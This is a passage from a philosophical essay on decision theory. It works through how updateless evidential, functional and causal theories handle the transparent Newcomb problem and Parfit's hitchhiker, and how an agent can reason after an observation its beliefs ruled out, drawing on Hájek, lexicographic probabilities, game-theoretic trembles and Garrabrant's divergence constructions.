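where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu for its initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder. In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w conditional on the agent's following CS, which makes the theory a form of updateless EDT. In the causal version, it is roughly the probability that w would come about if the agent followed CS.

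The two versions can disagree about Newcomb problems. Meacham considers a closed-box case in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. An evidentialist that can bind itself will commit to one-boxing, because doing so is good evidence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. A causalist with the same ability still two-boxes, because binding itself cannot affect a forecast already made.

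Meacham reports a common complaint that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at the start. One reply is that the complaint begs the question if "should" already means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. Another is that a comprehensive strategy does respond to current beliefs, since they are part of its input. These replies answer the charge that the theory ignores evidence, but they aren't reasons to adopt it. Meacham argues for adopting it by appealing to its intuitive verdicts about particular cases.

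The theory also needs to specify which initial beliefs count. Meacham considers an agent's actual first beliefs an arbitrary choice and prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Another option is the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

Meacham's strategies take the agent's beliefs as part of their input, which creates a difficulty that Dai's algorithm avoids. Dai's algorithm takes raw data, so on seeing an empty box it only has to find "empty" in its table. An agent that follows cohesive decision theory must first have some beliefs about the empty box. If it was certain that its strategy was OT and that the predictor was perfect, conditioning on the empty box is undefined and gives it no beliefs to use. It could choose its strategy without those beliefs, but it would still need them to look up its action in that strategy.

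Meacham also discusses a visible-box problem whose rule removes the tie between OO and OT. The rule bars agents with TO and makes the predictor "stingy" towards agents with OT, so the predictor leaves B empty for them. OO is then worth about $1,000,000 and OT about $1,000. The two tie under the standard rule because what the agent would do with an empty box doesn't affect whether the predictor fills B.

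### Fiona's calculation

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also lets an agent one-box in front of a full box. The agent compares options by asking what would happen if its decision procedure returned a different output, rather than by using conditional probability. It sets the output directly in a model of the world and recalculates everything that depends on it, including other people's forecasts of it. Causal decision theory intervenes in the same way on the physical act. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the two theories' equations have the same form, and that the theories differ only in what they count as depending on the agent's choice. They conclude that an agent following functional decision theory does not one-box for the sake of good news.

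Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent problem with an agent called Fiona. Her model has one variable for what her procedure returns when she sees B full and another for what it returns when she sees B empty. The forecast depends on the "full" variable and determines whether B is full, which in turn determines which of the two variables controls her action.

When Fiona sees that box B is full, she uses this observation to pick which variable to intervene on, rather than conditioning on it. That variable is her choice on seeing B full. She considers setting it to one-boxing and to two-boxing, with q as the probability that she two-boxes on seeing B empty.

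If Fiona sets the variable to one-boxing, B is almost certainly full, and the "empty" variable determines her act only when the predictor errs. If she sets it to two-boxing, B is almost certainly empty, and the "empty" variable nearly always determines her act. As worked out earlier, her payoffs are $990,000 + $10q for one-boxing and $10,010 + $990q for two-boxing, so she takes only B. The paper misprints the second payoff as "$110,00 + q · $990"; the correct constant is 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

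The same passage contains a slip that matters more for understanding the theory. When Yudkowsky and Soares write out the quantity Fiona maximises, they treat B's being full as given. Neither their general formula nor the calculation that follows does this. If Fiona took the full box as given, she would take both boxes, as an updating agent does. Her conclusion depends on letting the contents of B vary. Even while she sees the million dollars, she evaluates two-boxing by imagining a situation in which the money is almost certainly not there.

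If the predictor is perfect, Fiona's two totals become $1,000,000 and $1,000q. Two-boxing on a full box now has probability zero, but both totals are still defined, because calculating the effect of an intervention does not require dividing by the probability of the action.

It does not tell her what to do with an empty box, however. Yudkowsky and Soares state that the correct value of q is 1, which is true for their fallible predictor. Let r be the probability that Fiona one-boxes on seeing B full. Deciding to two-box on an empty box then adds

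$1,000 × (0.01r + 0.99(1 − r)),

which is always positive. With a perfect predictor, it adds $1,000 × (1 − r). If Fiona has any doubt that she would one-box on a full box, she should two-box on an empty one. If she has none, the two acts tie. Dai's original version gives the same result, since it also evaluates one response at a time. The revised version compares complete maps, so doubts of this kind do not enter and the tie remains.

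Functional decision theory avoids conditioning, but Fiona needs to be told which things in the world depend on the output of her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory method for working this out from observation, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They mention in a footnote that some people hope for an evidential version, which would condition on "my procedure returns this output". That statement is mathematically false for every output except the actual one, and they know of no definition of probability conditional on a mathematical falsehood. An evidential version would therefore already face the problem of impossible conditions when comparing options.

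### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift if she will withdraw $1,000 in town and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If the driver misjudges 1% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would not, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for a policy of refusing.

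Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. Being in town corresponds to seeing B full, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in box A. They suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how each story is told. The vivid detail is money left on a table in the Newcomb story and death in the desert in the driver story, where refusing to pay also betrays someone who saved your life. The problems also differ in structure, because an agent whom the driver leaves behind has nothing to decide. Her policy therefore specifies only whether to pay in town, and no tie like the one between OO and OT can arise.

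Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Causal and evidential agents would both precommit to paying if they had the chance.

Someone who holds the first view can accept the premise and reject the inference. Binding yourself in the desert gets you a lift, but paying once you are in town gets you nothing you do not already have. Meacham's objection also applies, because a problem in which the agent can bind herself differs from one in which she can't, and her choice in one does not settle what she should do in the other. The remaining argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider fundamental, is that agents who pay do better.

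Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, makes the same case by simulation. In Topper's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver predicts correctly only 70% of the time. Agents who are willing to pay lose $300,700 on average, and agents who refuse lose $700,000. Topper argues that if the agents willing to pay spread through a population, this directly shows the advantage of being willing to pay.

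The simulated population has around 10,000 agents, which meet in random pairs for about 100 rounds per generation. About 1% then reproduce and about 1% die, with high earners most likely to reproduce and low earners most likely to die. A further 0.1% switch to a random type. One game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. The starting population is one third functional agents, one third agents that always cooperate, and one third agents that always defect, as causal decision theory recommends. Each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time.

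Topper reports that functional agents perform well in such games, but their main competitors are causal agents. Topper leaves EDT aside as unpopular and problematic, so the simulation does not compare updating EDT with updateless EDT. Because the signal is wrong one time in ten, no agent has to respond to an observation that its own policy rules out. Letting high earners reproduce also assumes that the rational policy is the one that earns most. Two-boxers reject that assumption, though they agree that one-boxers get richer.

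### What would a non-payer do in town?

Suppose now that the driver is a perfect predictor. Before offering a lift, the driver has to ask what the hitchhiker would do in town. Chris Leong (2018) points out in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that this question has a contradictory premise for some hitchhikers.

Suppose an agent never pays, and the driver brings to town only agents who pay there. If this agent is in town, the driver's rule implies that she pays, and her policy implies that she does not. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so any claim about what she would do in town can be proved. The driver therefore cannot use such proofs to decide whether to bring her.

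The transparent problem contains the same contradiction. To decide whether to fill B, the predictor must work out what an agent with TT would do on seeing B full, but such an agent never sees B full if the predictor is perfect.

Leong considers two simple repairs. The first gives the driver a tiny error rate. For example, the driver might draw a number from 1 to 10,000, pick up anybody if it is 1, and otherwise judge perfectly. Even if the number is 120, it makes sense to ask what a non-payer would have done if it had been 1. But an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from an almost perfect one, so the answer need not apply to the original problem. In the second repair, the driver checks whether it would be logically consistent for the agent to be in town. Leong objects that it is then unclear what an agent commits to when she commits to not paying in an impossible situation,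 especially as all contradictory situations seem alike.

Leong's own repair separates the situation from the information that represents it:

1. Describe each possible state of the world, leaving out how the agent decides. The agent is in the desert at the start, or in town later, or still in the desert later.
2. Match each state with the sequence of observations that an agent in it would make. The rules of the problem count as observations, as if an oracle had told her about them.
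3. Give the agent a fixed procedure that turns each sequence into a label for a state. It produces a label, and not the state itself, because for some agents the sequence describes no consistent state.
4. Let her decision algorithm take the label as its input and return an act. An algorithm that never pays returns "don't pay" for the label "town".
5. To find out what a non-payer would do in town, take the observations of an agent who can consistently be there, such as one who always pays. Feed them to the non-payer's procedure and algorithm, and read off the result.

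The driver offers a lift if the result is "pay". No step assumes that a non-payer is in town. Leong concludes that asking what an agent would do in an impossible situation is meaningless, but asking what it would do given an impossible input is not.

In an update to the post, Leong remarks that updateless decision theory already uses something very similar. By that account, the post's main contribution is to examine a part of the theory that people usually skip. An updateless agent's table has entries for observations that the agent could not make without contradiction, and a predictor forecasts the agent's responses to inputs that represent situations, not to the situations themselves.

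On this account, the entry for an excluded observation is a fact about how the agent's algorithm works, just as a calculator has a definite response to a sum that nobody will ever enter. Such an entry can matter a great deal, since agents with TT never use their entry for a full box, but the predictor reads it and leaves B empty because of it. Agents with OT have an equally well-defined entry for an empty box, but under the standard rule the predictor does not consult it. Leong's construction defines what it means for that entry to be O or T, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

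An agent that learns only from experience will not discover that its unused policy entries matter. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, an essay on how causal, evidential and updateless theories might coincide, considers a learner that plays the transparent game repeatedly against a perfect predictor. The learner sees a full box only in rounds when it one-boxes. It becomes certain that it one-boxes when the box is full, and it never tests its beliefs about what would happen if it two-boxed instead. A designer can make it one-box by giving it the initial belief that two-boxing would be catastrophic, or make it two-box by giving it the opposite belief.

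The essay suggests that the learner could get the missing data by running a copy of itself on the input "full", since what an algorithm returns on that input is a mathematical fact. The learner could then notice that B is empty in the rounds when the copy two-boxes. The essay does not turn this into a working method, and its author has since abandoned the general approach but stands by most of the observations.

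Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, applies the input construction to visible boxes. If the predictor is perfect and the agent sees the million, one-boxing is the only act consistent with the problem, so the question of what the agent should do is trivial. To get a real decision, Leong erases the information that B is full. Two kinds of agent are then possible, a one-boxer that sees a full box and leaves with $1,000,000 and a two-boxer that sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000. The input construction supplies the predictor's forecast about the two-boxer.

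Leong acknowledges that this broadens the question from what the agent should do when it sees the million to what it should do whatever it sees. A defender of the first view will refuse to make that change, because the agent in front of the full box already knows the box isn't empty and wants to know what to do with the money it can see.

### Does the policy need evidence at all?

If a policy is a table from inputs to acts, one can ask what work is left for evidential reasoning. With a perfect predictor that reads the table, one can find the value of a policy by playing the game through:

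1. Look up the policy's entry for "full".
2. If it is O, put $1,000,000 in B. If it is T, leave B empty.
3. Look up the entry for what B now holds, and pay out accordingly.

This procedure gives all four policies the same values as updateless EDT, but no step uses a conditional probability. A fallible predictor only adds an error rate to step 2. A causal agent that chose its policy before the predictor examined it would rank the four policies the same way.

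Conditioning on a policy makes a difference when the policy is evidence about something that does not depend on it. Suppose that nobody reads the agent's table, and B is full if the agent was born with a certain gene. Of those who would one-box on a full box, 99% have the gene, compared with 1% of those who would two-box, and this correlation holds among agents who reason as this one does. Updateless EDT still values OT at $990,010, as before, because the policy is strong evidence of the gene. Functional decision theory holds the gene fixed and recommends TT, because taking box A as well adds $1,000 whatever the chance that B is full.

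Updateless EDT is evidential because it treats a policy as evidence about everything correlated with it. The use of a table and the entries for impossible inputs do not depend on this. Dai's revised theory does not condition on a policy in this way, yet it has the same tie between OO and OT when the predictor is perfect.

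## Third view: an observation that occurs was never impossible

Suppose an agent is certain that it has policy OT, that the predictor never errs, and that the predictor follows the standard rule. It then looks and finds B empty. Those beliefs together imply that B is full, so on the third view the agent has learned that at least one of them is false. It should work out which, revise its beliefs, and choose accordingly.

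*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* briefly presents this view. If a hitchhiker who never pays finds herself in town, her situation is impossible according to her model of the world, but that model could be wrong.

The view relies on the difference between having probability zero and being impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, each sequence of results has probability zero, yet one of them will occur. Hájek (2003) uses this example in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* to show that an event with probability zero can happen. An agent can likewise give an empty box probability zero and still form beliefs when it finds one. An empty box cannot occur together with OT, the standard rule and an infallible predictor.

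The problem also matters outside this puzzle. EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible, and Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, considers this an important argument for causal decision theory. If the third view is right, the agent never has to condition on the impossible.

### What might have gone wrong

The agent in front of the empty box has at least four explanations to consider:

- The predictor erred. It took an agent who would one-box on a full box for one who would not.
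- The agent does not have OT. It sincerely expected to leave the $1,000 behind, but it would in fact have taken both boxes on seeing the million, and the predictor foresaw this.
- Somebody misdescribed the set-up. Under the strict rule, a perfect predictor leaves B empty for every agent with OT, and under the matching rule it may do so.
- The agent is not the real chooser. It is a model that the predictor is running in order to find out what the real chooser would do.

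Under any of the first three explanations, B is empty whatever the agent does next. One-boxing gets nothing and two-boxing gets $1,000, so the agent can decide what to take without knowing which explanation is true. If the agent might be a model, its choice could affect what someone else finds in B, which makes the decision harder.

The explanation for an empty box can matter for other decisions even when it doesn't affect which boxes the agent should take. Suppose a bystander offers the agent a ticket that pays $100 if the predictor erred. To value the ticket, the agent needs a probability that the predictor erred, given the empty box.

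### Letting everyone be slightly fallible

One way to get such a probability is to suppose that everyone involved makes occasional mistakes, solve that problem, and see what happens as the mistakes become rarer. *Approximate Truth of Perfectness* (2012), an experimental study of whether people find this way of reasoning appealing, states the general principle of treating a border case as the limit of ordinary cases.

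Small prediction errors break the tie between OO and OT under the standard rule. If the predictor errs with probability e, OT is worth $1,000e more than OO. At an error rate of 1%, this is the $10 difference found earlier. OT is better at every positive error rate, so an agent that compares the policies before taking the limit as e goes to zero chooses OT.

The result also depends on which errors the agent allows for. Let m be the probability that the predictor is following the strict rule. If it is, an agent with OO gets about $1,000,000 and an agent with OT about $1,000. The possibility of a strict rule therefore favours OO by about $999,000m, while the possibility of a predictor error favours OT by about $1,000e. OO comes out ahead once m is more than about a thousandth of e. With a 1% error rate, a one in 100,000 chance that the rule is strict is enough to cancel OT's $10 advantage.

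Now set the strict rule aside and consider what the agent should believe after seeing the empty box. Let d be the probability that the agent has misjudged itself, so that it thinks it would one-box on a full box but would really two-box. Suppose this is independent of whether the predictor errs. There are then two ways for B to be empty:

- The agent is right about itself and the predictor errs, with probability (1 − d)e.
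- The agent is wrong about itself and the predictor is right, with probability d(1 − e).

Given an empty box, the probability that the predictor erred is

(1 − d)e / [(1 − d)e + d(1 − e)],

which is close to e/(e + d) when both numbers are small. The table shows what happens to it as e shrinks, for three assumptions about how fast d shrinks.

| Chance of self-misjudgement | e = 1% | e = 0.01% | e = 0.0001% | Limit |
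|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = e² | 99.0% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 1 |
| d = e | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| d = √e | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0 |

In the limit, the bystander's ticket is worth $100, $50 or nothing, depending on the row. Other values are possible. For example, if d is always three times e, the limit is 1/4 and the ticket is worth $25. Both error rates go to zero in every case, so the description "a perfect predictor and an agent who knows its own policy" fits all of these values equally well.

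Hájek describes a similar difficulty in geometry. Someone picks a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, even though the equator has no area and the point therefore had probability zero of landing there. One can try to derive the answer from narrower and narrower strips around the equator. But strips that are always wider in the west than in the east also shrink to the equator, and they give an answer above 1/2. Anyone who uses the method needs an independent reason to reject those strips.

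Symmetry provides a reason on a sphere, but there is no comparable symmetry between a predictor's mistakes about an agent and the agent's mistakes about itself, so the agent needs information about how often each kind occurs. If good predictors err once in a million games and one person in a thousand misjudges what they would do in front of a visible million, someone who finds B empty should be about 99.9% sure that they misjudged themselves.

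Leong's objection to the small-error method, that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, also applies here. Updating EDT's advice about a full box changes abruptly when the error rate reaches zero, so what an agent following it does at tiny error rates doesn't show what it would do at zero. The objection is weaker once the agent has seen the empty box, because if it concludes that the predictor erred, it no longer believes the predictor is perfect.

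### Conditional probability as the basic notion

The small-error method keeps the ratio formula and changes the probabilities that go into it. Hájek instead proposes to stop treating the formula as a definition of conditional probability. He accepts that the ratio gives the conditional probability whenever the condition has positive probability, but argues that a conditional probability may exist even where the ratio is undefined.

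Suppose someone rolls a die and you learn that it landed odd. Your probability that it landed even is now zero. Your probability that it landed even *given* that it landed even should still be 1, although the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. Similarly, an agent who settles on OT and trusts the predictor completely becomes certain that B will be full, but it can still ask what would be true given that B is empty.

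Some philosophers avoid the problem by requiring a rational agent to give every genuine possibility a probability above zero. Hájek replies that ordinary updating would then always be irrational, since it gives probability zero to whatever the evidence excludes. An omniscient being would also be irrational, since it is certain which possibility is actual.

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi both wrote axioms that start from conditional probabilities. The most important of Popper's for this purpose is

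P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Y and Z) × P(Y | Z).

If Z is a necessary truth and Y has a positive probability, dividing both sides by P(Y | Z) gives the usual ratio. If Y is "B is empty" and has probability zero, this equation, like the ratio formula, doesn't determine P(X | Y). But on Popper's approach, the agent already has a value for P(X | Y) and doesn't need to derive one.

The agent is not entirely free to choose these values. Suppose that, given an empty box, it assigns probability 0.7 to the predictor having erred and, given an empty box and an error, probability 0.5 to the predictor having confused it with somebody else. The axiom then requires it to assign this mix-up a probability of 0.35, given an empty box. But the axioms give no reason to start with 0.7 instead of 0.2, so the agent must still bring its own view of which mistakes are likely.

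Andrei Kolmogorov added a more elaborate definition to the ratio formula for such cases, but it does not fill this gap either. As Hájek notes, if one assignment of conditional probabilities satisfies the definition, so does any other that differs only in cases with a total probability of zero. So if the empty box has probability zero, the definition allows any value for a probability conditional on it.

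The agent doesn't need these numbers to choose between the boxes, but it must allow that at least one of its original premises could be false. Hájek's principle that a proposition has probability 1 given itself applies only to propositions that are true in some possible case. No possible case combines OT, the standard rule, an infallible predictor and an empty box, so Popper's axioms don't help an agent who treats all the premises as true by definition.

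Taking conditional probability as basic has a second advantage for EDT. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, argue that an agent who is still deliberating need not, or even cannot, assign probabilities to its own acts. Hájek points out that without those probabilities, the ratio formula cannot give EDT the probabilities it uses, those of outcomes conditional on acts, whatever the predictor is like. If those conditional probabilities are basic, an agent can compare OO, OT, TO and TT without first giving each policy a positive probability. This does not settle what to condition on. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017) considers agents who want to condition on their response to an observation without updating on the observation itself.

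### Ranking the possible mistakes

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) describes an agent with several probability distributions, ranked by priority. The agent compares options using the first distribution and uses the next only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

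Their example is a die that might land on an edge or a corner. Each of the six faces has probability 1/6 at level one, each of the 12 edges has probability 1/12 at level two, and each of the eight corners has probability 1/8 at level three. An agent with these beliefs prefers a bet that pays $1.01 on face 1 to a bet that pays $1 on face 2 or any edge. If the first bet pays only $1, the bets tie at level one, and the agent prefers the one that includes the edges.

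In the transparent problem, an agent could put "the predictor is right" at level one and "the predictor is wrong" at level two. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Policy | Level one: predictor right | Level two: predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OO | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| OT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| TO | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| TT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

OO and OT tie at level one, and OT wins at level two. TT's $1,001,000 at level two makes no difference because TT lost at level one.

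Blume and colleagues also give a rule for updating on an observation that level one rules out. The agent discards every level at which the observation has probability zero and applies the ratio formula at each remaining level. An agent with OT who sees B empty therefore discards level one, concludes that the predictor was wrong, and takes both boxes.

To allow for self-misjudgement, the agent has to place it in the order. If self-misjudgement goes below predictor error, an agent who sees an empty box is certain that the predictor erred. If both are at the same level, the agent divides its belief according to their weights at that level. If self-misjudgement goes above predictor error, the agent is certain that it misjudged itself. These arrangements correspond to the rows of the earlier table.

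The correspondence follows from a proof by Blume and colleagues that an agent with ranked beliefs has the same preferences as one with a single set of probabilities, some of them infinitesimal (above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number). The ratio formula then works without exception, because no possibility has probability zero. If e is infinitesimal and d is e², the probability that the predictor erred is almost exactly 1/(1 + e), which is infinitely close to 1. The agent still has to choose whether d is e² or √e, just as it has to choose an order for the levels.

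Ranked beliefs are closely related to basic conditional probabilities. *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences* (Lee, 2012) explains that ranked beliefs whose levels don't overlap can serve as Rényi-style beliefs conditional on events with probability zero. Before the agent looks, however, ranked beliefs break the tie between OO and OT in favour of OT. Basic conditional probabilities provide beliefs for use after an empty box appears, but an agent who maximises ordinary expected utility beforehand still finds OO and OT equally good.

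Under both methods, an updating agent still takes both boxes when it sees that B is full. Suppose the agent has not settled on a policy and sees the million. When it conditions on a full box and two-boxing, it discards the level at which the predictor is right, so it values two-boxing at $1,001,000. This removes the 0/0 and the jump at error rate zero. The agent now takes both boxes even when the predictor is right with probability 1, and so almost always finds B empty.

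Blume and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the states do not depend on what the agent chooses, a plan that is best beforehand is also best after each observation, including observations that level one excludes. In the transparent problem, the probability of a full box depends on the policy, so the theorem does not guarantee that planning in advance and choosing on the spot will agree. They disagree in the last example, where OT is best beforehand and two-boxing is best after seeing a full box.

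### Positions that a player's own strategy excludes

Game theorists have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. A strategy in a game assigns a move to every position in which a player might have to choose, including positions that never arise if everyone follows their strategies. A foolish move at such a position does not lower the player's expected payoff, just as the second letter of OO does not lower the agent's expected payoff against a perfect predictor.

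Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium to deal with the unreached parts of games. A strategy must be a best response to the other players' strategies and also to some sequence of versions of them that contain small errors, called trembles. The trembles give every move a positive probability and shrink towards zero along the sequence. If the only trembles are the predictor's errors, OT passes this test and OO fails.

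*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) requires the theorist to specify what a player believes has happened so far at every point where that player has to move, including points off the expected path. The player's move must then be part of the best strategy for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, and Pimienta's *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments* explains that consistent beliefs must, loosely, be explainable by small trembles that would lead to the position.

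This requirement doesn't settle what the agent should believe about the empty box. Each row of the earlier table is the limit of a sequence of small trembles, so each counts as an acceptable belief. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) found that beliefs obtained this way need not even fit any single hypothesis about the opponents' strategies, although Kreps and Wilson had claimed that they would.

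The comparison is closest when a player reaches a position that their own strategy rules out. The player must then consider whether they have made a mistake, just as the agent wonders whether it really has OT. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss how seriously players should take their own future mistakes, and two small games show why this question is difficult.

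In one game, Ann can keep the next move or hand it to Bob. Whoever has the move chooses whether both get 1 or both get 0. Selten's test allows Ann to hand over the move, because she may think that she is more likely than Bob to slip. Yet she could never do worse by keeping the move and choosing 1. In the other game, Ann plays alone. She can take 1 immediately or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. A rival test by Eric van Damme allows her to continue, because it lets her ignore her own possible slips. Blume and Meier find this odd, since continuing only adds a chance of making a mistake.

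Blume and Meier propose that players should regard their own future mistakes as possible but infinitely less likely than the combined mistakes of everyone else. If the agent in front of the empty box applied this principle to its misjudgement of itself, d would shrink much faster than e, and the agent would be certain that the predictor erred. A predictor who reasoned the same way would be certain that the agent had misjudged itself. Blume and Meier accept such disagreements between players. But they are choosing a rule that avoids bad strategies in both games, and they have no evidence about who actually makes more mistakes. The agent needs that evidence to work out why B is empty.

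The analogy has another limit. A player usually reaches an excluded position because somebody made an unexpected move, but the agent sees the box before making any move, and a forecast of what it would do rules out the observation. The entries that matter in the forecast are therefore those the predictor consults. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of a strategy as a plan of action does not match how game theorists use the concept, because a strategy also includes the considerations that make the plan optimal. The "full" entry of TT fits this description well, since it explains why the agent's best remaining option is to take the $1,000. The "empty" entry of OT has no such role under the standard rule.

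### The agent might be the predictor's model

The remaining explanation is that the agent is mistaken about where it is. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running a detailed model of the agent, showing the model a full box, and recording what it does. If the model has experiences, it sees the million and wonders whether to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees a full box may then be unable to tell whether it is the model or the real agent.

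Let s be the probability that it is the model. Assume that the agent cares about the real chooser's money and that the real chooser will one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one. There are two cases:

- If the agent is the model, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real B, and the real chooser gets $1,000,000. Two-boxing causes the predictor to leave B empty, and the real chooser gets $1,000. One-boxing gains $999,000.
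- If the agent is the real chooser, one-boxing gets $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets $1,001,000. One-boxing loses $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore better if

$999,000 × s > $1,000 × (1 − s),

which means that s is greater than 1/1,000. In general, the threshold is the amount in A divided by the prize in B. If A held $500,000, the agent would need to be more than 50% sure that it was the model.

With the usual amounts, a slight suspicion of being the model is enough. If there is one model and one real chooser, both see a full box, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, then s is 1/2, which is 500 times the threshold. The reasoning also works for a causal decision theorist, because the model's act causes the predictor to fill the real box. It therefore doesn't support EDT in particular.

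For an evidential agent, this view gives a value to two-boxing in front of a full box, which previously had no defined value. Under a perfect predictor, no real chooser does this, but the predictor's model of the chooser can. If the real chooser will then take the $1,000 when the large box is empty, two-boxing on a full box is worth $1,000. Under the small-error method, the same act was worth $1,001,000. An agent therefore takes both boxes if it explains the apparently impossible act by a predictor error, but only one if it explains the act by being the model.

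Under the standard rule, the predictor needs to know only what the agent would do on seeing B full, so it has no reason to show a model an empty box, and if it did, the model's choice would not affect the real B. An agent with OT who sees B empty therefore has no reason to give up the $1,000, even if it suspects that it is a model. Under the strict rule, the predictor also uses the response to an empty box. If the model would also one-box on seeing B full, the stakes are again $999,000 against $1,000, and the threshold is again 1/1,000.

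The predictor might not run anything that has experiences. It could rely on statistics about similar people, or read the agent's policy from a description of the agent's decision procedure. On Leong's construction, an algorithm has a definite response to an input even if nobody experiences the corresponding situation. If an agent is certain that the predictor uses one of these methods, s is zero and the argument gives the agent no reason to one-box.

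The argument also depends on what the agent wants. If it cares only about its own experiences, then when it is the model it has no reason to enrich the real chooser, and may prefer to enjoy a simulated $1,001,000 for as long as the simulation runs. If it cares partly about the real chooser, the threshold for s rises. For example, if the agent values a dollar for the real chooser at one cent when it is the model, the gain from one-boxing falls from $999,000 to $9,990, and s has to be above about 9.1%.

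Finally, the agent must know something about where its copies are and what they see. A perfect predictor must prevent its model of the agent from noticing that it is a model. Otherwise the model could one-box to get B filled, and the real agent, knowing it was real, could take both boxes and make the prediction wrong.

Even if the copies are indistinguishable, people disagree about how to calculate s. Suppose there is one chance in 800 that the predictor uses a conscious model, and that if it does, both the model and the chooser see a full box. One method keeps that chance fixed and splits it equally between the two, so s is 1/1,600. Another gives more weight to possibilities in which more observers see a full box, so s is 1/801. An agent who uses the first method takes both boxes, while one who uses the second leaves the $1,000.

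## What "if I see a full box, I take one" does to the probabilities

Updateless EDT compares policies by supposing that the agent has each of them in turn. This works if the agent can list its policies, but with two acts and 20 possible observations there are already more than a million. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) argues that a powerful agent can't realistically settle all its responses in one big computation and has to do some new work when a situation arises.

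An agent might therefore wait until it sees the box and choose only its response to what it sees, while still using the probabilities it had beforehand. In 2017 Garrabrant asked what such an agent should condition on. Conditioning on "B is full and I one-box" would update on the observation, while conditioning on "I one-box" would leave out that the choice is a response to a full box. The agent needs to suppose that it one-boxes *given* a full box, which is not an ordinary event. The prior gives one-boxing some probability given a full box, but it does not determine how everything else would change if that probability were 1.

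### Garrabrant's three constructions

Garrabrant looks for a new distribution, Q, that makes the act certain given the observation and otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior, P. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each possibility:

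D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) × log[Q(w) / P(w)],

where the sum runs over possibilities w. The divergence is zero only when Q and P are the same, and D(Q‖P) generally differs from D(P‖Q). For an observation o and an act a, there are three constructions:

1. Minimise D(Q‖P) among distributions with Q(a | o) = 1.
2. Minimise D(P‖Q) among distributions with Q(a | o) = x, then let x rise to 1.
3. Minimise D(P‖Q) among distributions that give probability x to "o occurs and the agent does not do a", then let x fall to 0.

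Constructions 2 and 3 need a limit because D(P‖Q) is infinite whenever Q assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under P. Garrabrant's example has two observations and two acts, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent supposes that it does a1 given o1.

| | Prior | Constructions 1 and 3 | Construction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and a1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o1 and a2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
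| o2 and a1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o2 and a2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total for o1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The results differ because a divergence has two parts, one for changes to the probabilities of the observations and one for changes to the probabilities of the acts given each observation. In D(Q‖P), the second part weights a change to the acts given o1 by the *new* probability of o1, so making o1 less likely shrinks that part. In D(P‖Q), the weight is the *old* probability of o1, which is fixed, so construction 2 leaves the probability of o1 unchanged. Construction 3 also uses D(P‖Q), but it restricts the probability of "o1 and a2", and making o1 less likely is one way to satisfy that restriction.

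Constructions 1 and 3 amount to ordinary conditioning on the *material conditional*, the statement that either o does not occur or the agent does a. Construction 2 keeps the probability of the observation fixed, and gives any proposition X the probability

Q(X) = P(o) × P(X | o and a) + P(not o) × P(X | not o).

Garrabrant prefers construction 2, on the ground that an agent's choice of act should not change the probability of what it observes.

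Philosophers have debated the same mathematics as a question about learning. In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four quadrants, two in Red Territory and two in Blue. She then hears that if she is in Red Territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of its two quadrants. Minimising D(Q‖P) lowers her probability of being in Red Territory from 50% to about 46.7%, although the message does not seem to be evidence about whether she is there. Minimising D(P‖Q) leaves it at 50%.

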